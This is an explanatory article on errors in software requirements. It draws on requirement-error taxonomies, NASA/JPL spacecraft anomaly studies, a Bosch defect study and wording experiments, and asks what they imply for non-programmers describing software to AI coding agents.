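# Errors people make when specifying what software should do: the evidence, and what it predicts for non-programmers directing AI

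## What counts as an error in saying what software should do

A software requirement is a statement of something a program must do or a condition it must meet. A program's requirements together make up its specification, which may be a formal document or two lines of an email. A program can satisfy its whole specification and still be wrong, because the person who wrote the specification left something out, wrote something untrue or used words that can be read in two ways. Such a flaw is a requirement defect. In a programming error, by contrast, the requirement is sound but the code doesn't meet it.

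For most of the history of computing, a programmer had to turn what someone wanted into software. Now someone with no training can describe a program in everyday language to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes software on request. The quality of the description therefore matters to many more people.

*SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's summary of accepted knowledge in software engineering, lists two main problems with requirements in real projects. Requirements are incomplete when nobody has told the engineers about some of the needs, and ambiguous when the wording can be read in several ways but only one is correct. A small example shows both problems and two other kinds of error.

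The owner of a clothing shop asks a developer for "20% off for members". The developer adds the discount, and a member who buys a $50 shirt pays $40. Then a member buys a jacket that the shop has marked down from $100 to $70. She might owe $56 (a fifth off the sale price), $50 (a fifth of the original price, on top of the markdown) or $70 (no double discounts). When the owner sees the receipt, they have a firm opinion about which price is right, but they never told the developer. Leaving that out is an omission, and the request has at least two more, because it doesn't cover refunds or expired memberships either.

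The word "members" causes a different problem, ambiguity. The owner means the 300 people who pay a yearly fee, but on the shop's website the word means anyone with an account, so the developer can follow the rule in two ways that give different results at the till. If the shop's flyer advertises a 25% discount and the owner typed 20, the requirement is clear but wrong. If the developer multiplies the price by 0.2 instead of 0.8, so that the shirt sells for $10, the error is a coding mistake and not a fault in the owner's request.

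The boundaries between these kinds of error are less clear than the example suggests. The jacket case could count as ambiguity (20% off *what*?) as easily as omission, and two careful people may well classify the same complaint differently.

The computer is little help in catching these errors. *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) states that a computer system "is not aware of human intentions", so some human mistakes will always escape it, and that the system's design determines which ones it can detect. For example, a form can reject a discount of 200%, but it can't tell that an owner who entered 20% meant 25%.

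### From a human error to a visible failure

The owner, thinking about sales, never considers returns. This is the human error. *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors* (Walia and Carver, 2009) defines an error as a defect in the human thought process, which in requirements work means a misconception of what the user or customer needs. Because of this error, the specification has no rule for refunding a discounted item, and that omission is the requirement defect. The shop's existing refund routine pays back the catalogue price, which was correct until the discount began. Nobody has told the developer to change it, so the routine now contains a fault, the concrete form of the error in the software. Three weeks later a member returns a shirt that cost her $40 and receives $50. Only this last event is a failure, meaning that the running program does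 not do what its users require.

One error may cause several faults, different errors may cause identical ones, and some faults never lead to a failure. If no member returns anything, for example, nobody learns that the rule is missing. Mahaju, Carver and Bradshaw (2023), in *Human Error Management in Requirements Engineering*, note that the effects of these errors often surface only much later in development. This delay is part of what makes the errors expensive, because by then other work depends on them. Each requirement generally leads to many design decisions, and each of those to many decisions in the code, according to the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*.

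Researchers and standards bodies use different terms for the links in this chain. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, defines an error as a human action that produces an incorrect result in its *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies* (2010, inactive since March 2020). It reserves "fault" for a defect encountered while the software is running, so the missing refund rule is a defect but not a fault if a reviewer spots it on paper. Walia and Carver also call flaws in a requirements document faults. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), use "error" for an incorrect state inside the system rather than a human action. Two studies that both report "errors" may therefore have counted different links in the chain.

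### The human errors behind bad requirements

Walia and Carver set out to list the human errors from which faulty requirements come. Their search returned more than 25,000 papers. They cut these to 482 by title, abstract and keywords, read those, and kept 149, of which 108 came from software engineering and 41 from psychology. They sorted the errors in them into 14 classes under three types:

- People errors (six classes) include poor communication, leaving out someone who should have had a say, and ignorance of the field or of the particular application.
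- Process errors (five classes) lie in the method: how a team gathers, analyses, traces and manages its requirements.
- Documentation errors (three classes) happen in the writing down, whether or not the author understood the need.

Nearly every class comes with an example of an error and a fault it might cause, drawn from two sample systems. In a system for trading loans, nobody consulted a bank lender who needed it to handle adjustable-rate loans, so the requirements cover only fixed-rate ones. In an ambulance dispatch system, the requirements author misunderstood the order of events and had the software update an ambulance's status after sending it out, so a dispatcher could send the same ambulance twice in the short time before the update. In another loan example, the requirements author knew that large loans need different treatment but wrote the same rule for them as for other loans.

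Six of the thirteen paired examples end in something missing from the requirements, and each of the six belongs to a different class, including failed communication, weak analysis and bad organisation of the document. "Omission" describes the flaw in a specification but indicates little about its cause. The examples are illustrations, and the review reports no frequencies. Each class in the list covers errors that researchers have reported or proposed, and these could be common or rare.

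Walia and Carver ran three experiments with students to test whether the list helps people find faults. The students inspected a requirements document, learned to trace the faults to errors in the list, and inspected the document again. All of them found a considerable number of further faults. A second inspection might find more faults even without the list, so the second experiment added a control group that inspected twice without it. The group with the list did significantly better on the re-inspection. Results from working engineers would be stronger evidence than these results from students.

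Mahaju, Carver and colleagues later acknowledged that the 2009 scheme does not rest on a strong theory of human error. In *Development of a Human Error Taxonomy for Software Requirements*, Anu, Hu and colleagues (2018) built a successor on categories from the psychologist James Reason. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) explains the basic division to spreadsheet researchers. Mistakes are errors in the intention itself, while slips and lapses are errors in carrying it out. An owner who types 20 instead of 25 has made a slip of attention. One who meant to exclude gift cards but forgot to write it has had a lapse of memory. One who wrongly believes that the discount will pay for itself has made a mistake. Rereading the request will not reveal the mistake, because the words match what the owner intended.

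Anu, Walia and colleagues compared the two schemes, using a control group, in *Effectiveness of Human Error Taxonomy during Requirements Inspection*. They found that inspectors using the newer scheme detected faults faster and more effectively than those using the older one. Walia and Carver worked on both schemes and on the comparison, so it is not an independent test.

### Two kinds of checking

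Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether software matches its specification, from validation, which is checking whether it is what people wanted. In everyday talk, both are called "testing". NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes verification as proof that "the product was done right" and validation as proof that "the right product was done". For verification, engineers collect evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in the requirements. For validation, they put it in its intended environment, with its real users where possible, and compare what happens with what those people expected.

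The shop's discount passes verification. A tester buys a shirt as a member, pays $40 and records a pass. No such test will cover refunds, because testers derive their tests from the specification, which has no refund rule. Validation would mean running the till for a day with a real cashier, real sale items and people returning things. NASA describes systems that complete verification, then fail at a critical point in validation and need extensive rework. To prevent this, NASA recommends describing early on how people will use the product, and continuing to talk to them.

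One can also check the requirements before any product exists. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in slides for a systems engineering conference, lay out four checks in a two-by-two table:

| | Requirements | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Are they well made, for instance correct and complete? | Does evidence show that it satisfies the requirements? |
| Validation | Do they represent what the customer needs? | Does it satisfy those needs in realistic use? |

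All four depend on somebody knowing the answer. An owner who has never thought about returns has no expectation about them for a validator to collect, and may not form one until a customer tries to return something.

People also disagree about whether the till has failed if it did exactly what the owner asked. Avižienis and colleagues say it has, because they count a service as failing if it breaks its specification or if the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. In the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a defect is likewise measured against what the software "is intended to do". Someone who measures only against the written text would record no failure at the shop.

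### Three ways of measuring

Most of the evidence on requirement defects comes from one of three methods, and each has its own blind spot.

The most common method in industry is to log defects as they turn up and classify them later. The IEEE standard has one field for whether something is wrong, missing or extra, and another for the activity that introduced the defect, such as requirements work or coding. This method uses real projects and can cover thousands of defects, but it leaves out those nobody found because, as IEEE states, a defect can't be classified before it is detected. Errors that benefit users may go unreported, since a customer who gets $50 back for a $40 shirt is unlikely to complain.

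Classifying individual faults is also subjective, especially in the requirements phase, according to earlier findings that Walia and Carver cite. Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once a failure is known, that someone should have foreseen it. The IEEE scheme classifies ambiguous statements as "wrong", so a count based on it cannot show how many defects were ambiguities.

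Experiments avoid much of this when the researcher sets a task with a known correct result and counts departures from it. Mahaju and colleagues describe one by Huang, who gave 55 students in a programming contest a task with a small step to complete at the end; 23 of them, or 42%, left it out. Because the researcher knows how many errors there are, an experiment can also measure the detection rate, the share of those errors that a person finds when checking. But in these experiments somebody else has already decided what the software should do. Huang's students were told what was needed, so the experiment could not show the shop owner's main difficulty, which is not knowing their own needs. Tasks are also usually short, and participants are often students.

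Audits look for errors in software already in use, such as a company's working spreadsheets. Researchers commonly sort spreadsheet errors into mechanical slips (such as a mistyped number), faulty logic and omissions. But the finished product does not record what its maker intended. An auditor who finds a 20% discount that applies to sale items in the shop's code cannot tell whether the owner wanted that. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) warns that inspecting only the spreadsheet is likely to miss "many or even most errors", and recommends examining the requirements and designs as well. For software built for personal use, there may be none to examine. Sorting errors by their human cause is even harder at this stage. *Thinking is Bad* cautions against assuming that the division into mistakes, slips and lapses works reliably on finished spreadsheets until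 researchers have tested it.

### Why the counts do not compare

Two sound studies can produce error rates that look contradictory because they use different denominators. Suppose ten shop owners each hold five sessions with a coding agent and write 20 rules for their checkout, 200 in all. Three of the written rules are wrong, and nine rules the shops needed are missing. The twelve defects came from six of the owners, in nine of the 50 sessions.

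| Unit | What the researcher divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 3 wrong rules out of 200 | 1.5% |
| Session | 9 sessions with a defect out of 50 | 18% |
| Person | 6 owners with a defect out of 10 | 60% |
| Defect | 9 omissions out of 12 defects | 75% |

All four figures are correct. A journalist could report that people get 1.5% of rules wrong or that 60% of people get something wrong, and the second sounds forty times worse. The 75% describes the make-up of the defects, not an error rate, so it would stay the same if the owners had written ten times as many flawless rules.

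At the same error rate per cell, a larger spreadsheet is more likely to contain an error. If each cell has a chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, a sheet of *n* cells contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1% per cell, a sheet of 100 cells has a 63% chance of containing an error. Errors in real spreadsheets are rarely independent, because people copy formulas that contain mistakes, so this calculation is rough even when a study reports both *p* and *n*.

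Omissions are the hardest errors to measure on any such scale. Wrong rules can be counted as a share of the 200 that somebody wrote, but missing rules have no known total because no one can list every rule the owners might have needed. The count of nine omissions in the example also depends on the checker, and one who had once worked a returns desk might have found fifteen.

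## Safety-related errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft software

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft for NASA, write a report when software doesn't work as expected in testing. These reports can reveal requirements that nobody had thought of. In 1993 Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at JPL, published a study of 387 software errors from two missions: Voyager, a pair of probes launched toward the outer planets in 1977, and Galileo, launched toward Jupiter in 1989.

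*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of her paper on a computer science blog, lists 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These 209 errors are 54% of the total. "Embedded" software runs inside a machine and controls it, so a wrong output can fire a thruster or switch off a heater.

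The projects found all 387 errors during integration and system testing, when engineers join the parts of a spacecraft and try them together, before anyone relied on the software in flight. Lutz wanted to know why so many dangerous errors had lasted until this stage.

### From the fault back to its causes

Lutz worked backwards in three steps. She first identified what was wrong in the program, which she called the program fault. She then looked for the human error behind it, such as a developer misunderstanding how two components exchange data. Finally, she looked for what in the project's way of working had made that error likely, such as too little contact between the software developers and the systems engineers, who design the spacecraft as a whole.

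She sorted the program faults into four kinds:

- Behavioural faults, where the program performs a function but not in the way the requirements call for. These accounted for 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
- Operating faults, where the program leaves out an operation it needs, often a check that incoming data are reasonable.
- Conditional faults, which are nearly always a wrong value for a condition or limit. Of these, 73% were safety-related, compared with 54% of all the errors. A limit may be a single number, but the software uses it to decide when to act.
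- Interface faults, where the program interacts incorrectly with another part of the system.

The safety-related interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other teams, rather than within the team. The most common flaw in the process was that nobody had adequately identified or understood the interface. Some hardware behaviour was undocumented, and some interface specifications did not exist or never reached the developers.

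For the other three kinds, the main human error was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements, which are a subset of the 209 safety-related errors. This figure is different from the "over 90%" that some writers attribute to a JPL study.

Safety-related errors more often began in the requirements, while other errors tended to begin later, in the design phase, when engineers decide how the software will meet its requirements. Safety-related functional faults were more than twice as likely as other functional faults to come from imprecise or unsystematic specifications.

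This contrast is more reliable than the separate percentages, because both groups of errors come from the same projects and the same stage of testing. The percentages depend on that stage, since errors that developers found while testing a single module never reached integration testing. The 387 errors therefore probably leave out some of the projects' plain coding errors. The contrast may also be partly due to the type of software. Programs that guard against breakdowns have to cover situations that are hard to list in advance, so they may be prone to missing requirements whatever methods a project uses.

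Twenty years later, NASA (2013) described a review of spacecraft software with a similar result. Most of the 130 root causes in the review came from poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, and few were coding errors. This count combines requirements and design, which Lutz had counted separately.

### Requirements discovered in flight

The 1993 study covers only errors found before the software was in use. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2003) examines the 189 most critical anomaly reports from seven spacecraft in flight, including Galileo. Operators file such a report whenever a spacecraft does something unexpected, whether or not its software is at fault.

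Of the 189 reports, 44 led to action on the flight software. Fifteen needed only a change to the code and nine a change to the design. Eleven produced a new requirement. The remaining nine included faulty patches and reports with too little information to classify.

In all eleven cases, the engineers added a new requirement rather than correcting a wrong one. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events. On one spacecraft, an unexpected outflow of debris temporarily blocked the craft's view, and it had trouble working out its position. On another occasion, both units of a redundant pair failed, causing a message queue to overflow and the computer to restart.

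The other four compensated for hardware. In one, protective software had correctly switched off a failed component. Engineers then realised that the two backups might later fail in a worse way. If they did, the software would need to turn the "least-failed" component back on, but no requirement covered this.

These eleven cases exclude problems that the engineers solved without changing the flight software. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2003) reexamined the same 189 reports using a wider definition. It also counted new rules for the people operating the spacecraft, and cases in which the software was right but somebody had misunderstood what it was supposed to do. It compared these reports with test reports from the twin Mars Exploration Rovers, a set that *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004)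 extended to 463 reports.

| What the report revealed, and the response | Rover tests (463 reports) | Seven spacecraft in flight (189 critical reports) |
|---|---|---|
| New requirement, software changed | 46 | 11 |
| New requirement, operating procedure changed | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstood requirement, documentation changed | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstood requirement, nothing changed | 26 | 4 |
| Total | 80 (17%) | 25 (13%) |

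The two percentages are not a fair comparison of testing with flight, because the test reports include trivial problems, the flight reports include only critical ones, and the two sets come from different spacecraft. In both settings, though, people discovered requirements that nobody had written down and misread existing ones.

The number of missing requirements found in flight also depends on what counts as a requirement. One spacecraft ran into trouble when it sent two streams of data at once, so the team made a rule that operators send one at a time. Counting such rules raises the total from 11 to 18. A rule for operators is cheaper and less risky to introduce than new flight software. But Lutz and Mikulski found several anomalies in which operators had not followed a procedure, and they recommend changing the software where a mistake would have severe consequences.

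In the 38 cases of misunderstanding, the software met its requirements but still surprised the people working with it. One tester assumed that a unit would reject commands sent while it was off, but the commands ran when the unit restarted, as the specification required. On one spacecraft, Lutz and Mikulski report, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. These requirements were stated, but a reasonable reader could take them to mean the opposite.

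In 26 of the test cases, the team changed nothing, although the same confusion could recur in flight. Lutz and Mikulski argue that such false alarms deserve attention because behaviour that surprises a tester may later surprise an operator.

### Whether anyone could have stated them earlier

Lutz and Mikulski reject the idea, implied by the common phrase "requirements elicitation", that a good process can draw out every requirement for a complicated system near the start of a project. Lutz had already drawn on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's list of assumptions that often prove false in control software, including the assumption that engineers can anticipate and correctly specify what the software should do in all possible circumstances.

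Part of the difficulty is how many failures are possible. Twenty components that can each work or fail have more than a million combinations, and the right response may also depend on the order in which they fail. Before launch, the need to fly with one particular damaged solar panel is one possibility among a great many. Other requirements come from how parts behave together. The rover engineers learned during a test that one component had to wait for a motor to finish its first movement, though the specification for each part could have looked complete.

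But a requirement can cover a case its author never imagined. Three of the seven rare events in flight led to an overflow, which happens when data exceed the space set aside for them. In 1993 Lutz had recommended writing requirements for "defensive design", including protection against overflows and checks on input. Such a general rule might have covered all three, although someone would still have had to decide which data the software should discard.

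Planning for a specific emergency can also work. One of the 44 reports was about a leaking valve, which operators closed with a command that engineers had created in case of excess pressure.

Lutz and Mikulski call the missing requirements "hard", meaning that they involved subtle, rare or unexpected circumstances, and find it difficult to see how a better development process could have prevented the omissions. They still consider a thorough search for hazards worthwhile in such critical systems, because seven of the eleven new requirements concerned rare events.

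The researchers' view that the omissions were hard to foresee is plausible, but nobody in these studies tested it. Hindsight bias usually makes events seem easier to foresee, so it does not obviously explain this view. However, the researchers worked at the laboratory whose projects had left the requirements out. The view could be tested by giving the original documents to engineers who did not know what had happened and asking them what was missing.

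The evidence shows that even skilled people can't be relied on to state every requirement in advance, but it doesn't show that most requirements are unknowable. Only 11 of the 189 critical reports, about 6%, led to a new requirement for the flight software. Lutz and Mikulski took this as a sign that testing had removed most requirement defects before launch.

That reading may be a little generous. Two of the seven spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, were lost at Mars. Engineers can send new software only to a spacecraft that still responds, so an omission serious enough to destroy one would probably not be among the eleven.

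### How far the spacecraft evidence reaches

The specialists in these studies had written specifications, separate test teams and a strong reason to be careful. Their experience shows that expertise and procedure do not eliminate omissions. The studies do not provide an error rate for the specialists or anyone else, because the later studies count anomaly reports rather than requirements.

Some of the causes are particular to spacecraft. Nobody can replace an antenna that jams on the way to Jupiter, as a shop would replace a broken receipt printer, so the software has to take on work that its developers never planned for. When Galileo's large antenna failed to open, engineers reprogrammed a computer to compress the scientific data.

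Ordinary business software may also have fewer serious faults after release. Lutz and Mikulski mention a study by Ostrand and Weyuker that found only ten high-severity post-release faults across thirteen releases of an inventory-tracking system. Ostrand and Weyuker did not examine what caused the faults, so we can't tell from their study whether missing requirements were also rarer in that system.

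All the spacecraft in Lutz's studies came from one laboratory, and she wrote or co-wrote every paper, so agreement among the papers is weaker support than a finding from an unconnected group would be. The classification also took place after the fact. For the 2003 comparison of testing and flight, Lutz and Mikulski, neither of whom worked on testing or operating the spacecraft, each classified every report separately and then settled their differences in discussion. This guards against one person's idiosyncrasies, but the paper does not report how often they initially disagreed.

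Their categories are based mostly on what the engineers changed, which the reports record. The 1993 study also covered what a developer had misunderstood and why. Those causes are harder to verify from a problem report, especially when the developer lacked information that another team had never thought to mention.

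## 588 requirement defects in a car component at Bosch

The spacecraft studies begin at integration testing, so they leave out requirement defects that people had already caught by reading the documents. One project team at the engineering company Bosch reported both the defects it caught by reading and those it found later. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* (Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, 2016) classifies all 588 reports that the team wrote about its system requirements in 4.5 years.

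The team was developing a voltage converter for a mild hybrid, a car whose electric motor assists a combustion engine. Five of the team's roughly 50 members were responsible for the system requirements, which describe what the converter as a whole must do. At least 30 members relied on these requirements to design hardware, write software or prepare tests. By the end there were about 2,000 requirements.

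Engineers caught 509 of the 588 defects by reviewing the requirements with a tester in the room. The other 79 were found later, some only when the team tested the converter in a vehicle.

Dividing 588 by 2,000 does not give the share of defective requirements, because one requirement can have several defects and the set of requirements kept changing during the project.

### The kinds of defect

IEEE 830, a standard for requirements documents, lists eight qualities of a good specification. The researchers classified each defect by the quality it violated. The last column gives the average working hours the team needed to repair a defect found after review.

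| Defect | Meaning | Found in review | Found later | Total | Hours per late repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | States something untrue or unwanted | 175 | 30 | 205 | 12 |
| Incomplete | Leaves out something needed | 135 | 19 | 154 | 17 |
| Not modifiable | Hard to change without causing errors | 72 | 3 | 75 | 6 |
| Ambiguous | Allows two or more readings | 41 | 7 | 48 | 11 |
| Not traceable | Lacks a link to its origin or to later work | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4 |
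| Inconsistent | Conflicts with another requirement | 22 | 9 | 31 | 29 |
| Not verifiable | No test could show whether the product meets it | 29 | 0 | 29 | – |
| Not ranked | Has no stated priority | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Incorrect and incomplete requirements make up 61% of the defects, and ambiguous ones 8%. Omissions make up 26%, a smaller share than in an earlier study by Lauesen and Vinter, cited by Langenfeld and colleagues, where about 60% of the defects were demands that nobody had stated. That study covered two specifications of roughly 100 requirements each. Reviewers can spot a wrong requirement by reading it but have to think of a missing one themselves, so a count that comes mostly from reviews may understate omissions.

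Reviewers caught every requirement that was impossible to test, probably because a test engineer attended each review. They did worst with inconsistencies, missing nine of the 31. A reviewer has to compare requirements to spot an inconsistency, and those requirements may be in different documents.

### A forgotten value, a missing fan and a reversed sign

For 395 of the 588 defects, the researchers could also record which part of the requirement was at fault, such as a number, a figure or a calculation.

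The team wrote its requirements with named parameters and kept the values in a database, so that different models of the converter could use different values. In seven cases, engineers entered a plausible value so they could run a test before they had the hardware data, then forgot to replace it. In 18 other cases, nobody had entered a value. Langenfeld and colleagues believe that software could detect these defects automatically. Software can easily find an empty field, but it can't distinguish a provisional number from a final one unless somebody has marked it.

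Another 34 defects, all found by reviewers, were forgotten special cases. For example, only some models had a cooling fan, but the requirement describing the fan didn't say that it applied only to those models. Engineers normally expressed differences between models through the parameter values, so when a requirement applied to just one model, its author had to remember to say so in the text. Whoever wrote the fan requirement presumably knew that some models had no fan, whereas for most of the omissions discovered in spacecraft during flight, the engineers had not thought of the rare event at all.

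Mistakes in calculations were harder to catch. Reviewers found 15 and missed seven. All seven had a wrong sign or a reversed comparison, such as "less than" in place of "greater than". A requirement with a reversed comparison is still clear, so a programmer can implement it exactly as written, and a tester who works from the same requirement will expect the same wrong result.

### What the late defects cost

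The team recorded repair hours only for the 79 defects found after review. The hours cover correcting the requirement and all the resulting work, including new code and new tests.

Inconsistencies took the most time, an average of 29 hours each, but this average covers only nine defects, and one of them took 86 hours. That defect involved 16 requirements for how error signals interact, spread over several documents. The other eight averaged about 22 hours.

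Incorrect requirements cost less per defect but more in total, because there were more of them. Multiplying the averages by the number of defects gives roughly 400 hours for incorrect requirements, 320 for incomplete ones, 260 for inconsistent ones and just under 80 for ambiguous ones. (The first figure includes three expensive defects that the researchers left out of their average because they could not tell when the team had found them.)

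Repairs also took longer the later the team found the defect, rising from an average of three to five hours in the early phases to 23 hours in vehicle testing. Langenfeld and colleagues take this as confirmation that delay adds to the work of fixing a defect. It probably does, but the defects found late may also have been harder ones. The 86-hour defect escaped review because it involved 16 requirements, which would have made it laborious to fix at any stage. The figures therefore can't show how much time the team would have saved by finding the same defects earlier.

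### Why no wording defects appeared after review

In 85 cases the fault was in the wording. Usually the author had departed from the project's agreed phrasing, for instance by writing "should". All 85 came from the reviews. The reports don't show whether reviewers found every such defect or whether the ones they missed caused no later problem that anybody detected.

The second explanation is believable because most of these defects were cosmetic. One requirement said that the control unit, rather than its output, had to reach a certain voltage, but engineers who knew the converter would have understood what was meant. Many of the flaws spread because authors copied an older requirement that already contained them.

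Twelve of the 85 were ambiguous and potentially more harmful. One used the word "average" without specifying which measurements to include. Two engineers could calculate different averages from the same data, and neither result would look obviously wrong.

Ambiguity did cause harm at Bosch, where seven ambiguous requirements escaped review and took 11 hours each to repair. The count of wording defects includes only 12 of the 48 ambiguous requirements, because the researchers assigned the others to a different part of the requirement or to none.

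The method may also partly explain why no late defects were classified as wording defects. One person classified the review reports and another classified the late reports. If the second person was less inclined to blame the wording, the classifications would differ even for similar defects.

### How far to trust the counts

To check the classification, the researchers compared independent judgements of 16 randomly chosen reports. The judgements agreed on 12 of them (75%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57. With so few reports, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Incorrect requirements (205) would still outnumber inconsistent ones (31) even if many defects were misclassified, but the order of the classes in the middle of the table might change.

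The researchers also tried to sort the defects by the human error behind them, using Walia and Carver's 2009 scheme. They gave up because different people sorted the defects differently.

The data include only defects found before any customer had driven a car with the converter, which was still six months from production. The researchers expected thorough testing to have uncovered all the critical defects, but the spacecraft teams had also tested thoroughly and still discovered new requirements in flight.

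### Experiments on passive voice and ambiguous pronouns

Unlike project records, an experiment can show what would have happened if an author had worded a requirement better, because it can give people the same task with different wordings.

Guides to writing requirements commonly advise against the passive voice, because "if the settings are changed" leaves out who changes them. In 2014 Femmer, Kučera and Vetrò tested this advice on 15 students. Each student read seven one-sentence requirements and drew a diagram for each of the people and things involved and the connections between them. Seven students read active sentences and eight read passive ones. Over the seven diagrams, the passive group left out an average of 7.9 connections per student, and the active group 4.1. The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.75, which is the chance that a random student in the passive group missed more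 connections than a random student in the active group, minus the chance of the reverse.

*A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found a much weaker and less certain effect. With so few students, one group may simply have been more skilled. Students who leave out a person or thing also leave out its connections, so the new analysis adjusted for this as well. That adjustment may go too far, because if passive wording causes a reader to miss a person or thing, the missing connections are part of the harm.

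The estimated effect of passive voice depends heavily on how the data are analyzed. In *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024), Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues compared several analyses of data from the same 15 students. The estimated share of cases in which passive voice leads to more missing connections ranged from 34% to 51%.

*Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) reports a second experiment, with a stronger design. The researchers recruited six students and 19 practitioners from six companies, and adapted four sentences from a real specification for processing data from the Mars Express spacecraft. Every participant drew diagrams for all four sentences, in random order, so the researchers could compare each person's diagrams across sentences. One sentence was sound, one was in the passive voice,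 one had an ambiguous pronoun and one had both flaws. In the pronoun example, a processing unit stores data and "it" must follow certain storage principles, but "it" could mean the unit or the data.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 100 diagrams and used it to simulate thousands more. The table shows how often a simulated diagram for a flawed sentence had more or fewer errors than one for the sound sentence. In the remaining cases, both had the same number of errors.

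| Errors compared with the sound sentence | Passive voice | Ambiguous pronoun | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More missing connections | 45.0% | 51.2% | 49.4% |
| Fewer missing connections | 25.0% | 20.2% | 22.2% |
| More wrong connections | 11.5% | 44.6% | 31.5% |
| Fewer wrong connections | 10.5% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

The ambiguous pronoun made wrong connections much more likely, while passive voice made little difference. A conventional test led to the same conclusion, with an effect size of 0.85 for the pronoun and 0 for passive voice, out of a maximum of 1.

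But each flaw appeared on its own in only one sentence, and every participant saw the same four sentences. If the one with the ambiguous pronoun was also harder for some other reason, the effect of that difficulty would have been counted as an effect of the pronoun. Frattini and colleagues describe separate supporting evidence from an earlier study by Kamsties and colleagues, in which students who rewrote requirements in a more formal notation misread between 20% and 37% of the ambiguous pronouns. However, the few studies of ambiguity in general had found a negligible effect on later work.

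### Readers who know the product

Familiarity with the product may explain some of this disagreement. Frattini and colleagues cite a car-industry study by Krisch and Houdek in which experts judged most requirements written in the passive voice unproblematic because the surrounding text supplied the missing information. The students in the 2014 experiment had only single sentences about an unfamiliar system.

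Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues (2026) pointed out this contrast in *Adapt the Object to the Subject* and tested part of it with 31 practitioners. Each participant rated ten requirements from public projects and ten that an AI model had written to fit the participant's own work. People felt more able to work with requirements that resembled their own. Half of the requirements contained flaws such as subjective language or weak verbs, but in the tailored requirements these flaws didn't change either of the two ratings participants gave. The study measured confidence, not whether participants understood the requirements correctly, so they may have supplied the right meaning or overlooked the problem.

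Evidence from working projects also suggests that many writing rules matter less than the guides imply. *Adopting Use Case Descriptions for Requirements Specification* (Frattini and Frattini, 2025) examined 1,188 business requirements at a large software company in Sweden and checked 273 structured descriptions of how people would use the system against established writing guidelines. Only a few departures from the guidelines showed an effect on later work, including describing a solution instead of the need behind it.

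The effect of a flaw can also depend on how the requirement is used. In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) ran five automated methods for finding the code that implements a requirement on 189 descriptions from a tourism system and a healthcare system. Pronouns, negative statements and long sentences made the methods less accurate. Details of the system's internal workings, which guides tell authors to leave out, slightly improved the results, possibly because they resemble the code. These methods only matched text to existing code, whereas an AI model given an ambiguous request has to choose a meaning and build on it.

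## Disputed counts of how many failures begin with requirements

The Bosch records cover only requirement defects, so they can't show what share of a project's errors begins in the requirements. Many engineers believe the share is large. In 1986 the safety researcher Nancy Leveson wrote that most accidents involving software are due to errors in the requirements specification. Johnson and Holloway, researchers at Glasgow University and NASA, quote her in their critique of such claims. Counts of the share range from about 5% to 44%.

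### Five counts

The highest figure comes from an analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44%. Changes after the system went into service accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

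Johnson and Holloway attribute a different breakdown to the same report: 40% requirements, 26% hardware, 17% use of the system, 11% software bugs and 6% maintenance. The incident analysis is the same in the 1995 and 2003 editions of HSE's *Out of control*, so a change between editions can't explain the difference. The 44% figure is more believable because it corresponds to 15 of the 34 incidents, and a split of 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 incidents matches all five of HSE's percentages to within one point. No whole number of incidents comes that close to 40%, since 13 would be 38.2% and 14 would be 41.2%.

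Fifteen incidents is a small sample, and they may not be typical, since HSE presents its case studies as examples of obvious, preventable defects. The category also covers more than software requirements. IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design*, an article from an equipment supplier, describes the 44% as cases where someone specified the wrong equipment for the job.

Johnson and Holloway report that Vinter analysed more than 1,000 bug reports from seven embedded-systems projects and traced 24% of them to requirements. Of these, 48% were misunderstandings (typically disagreements about what a requirement meant), 27% involved requirements that had changed, and 19% involved missing constraints. Missing constraints therefore account for less than 5% of all the reports. The changed requirements may not have been defects, because a requirement can be correct when it is written and change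 later, as when a shop raises its discount from 20% to 25%.

Beizer had earlier examined more than 16,000 bug reports from major US government-funded software projects and attributed only 8% of them to requirements.

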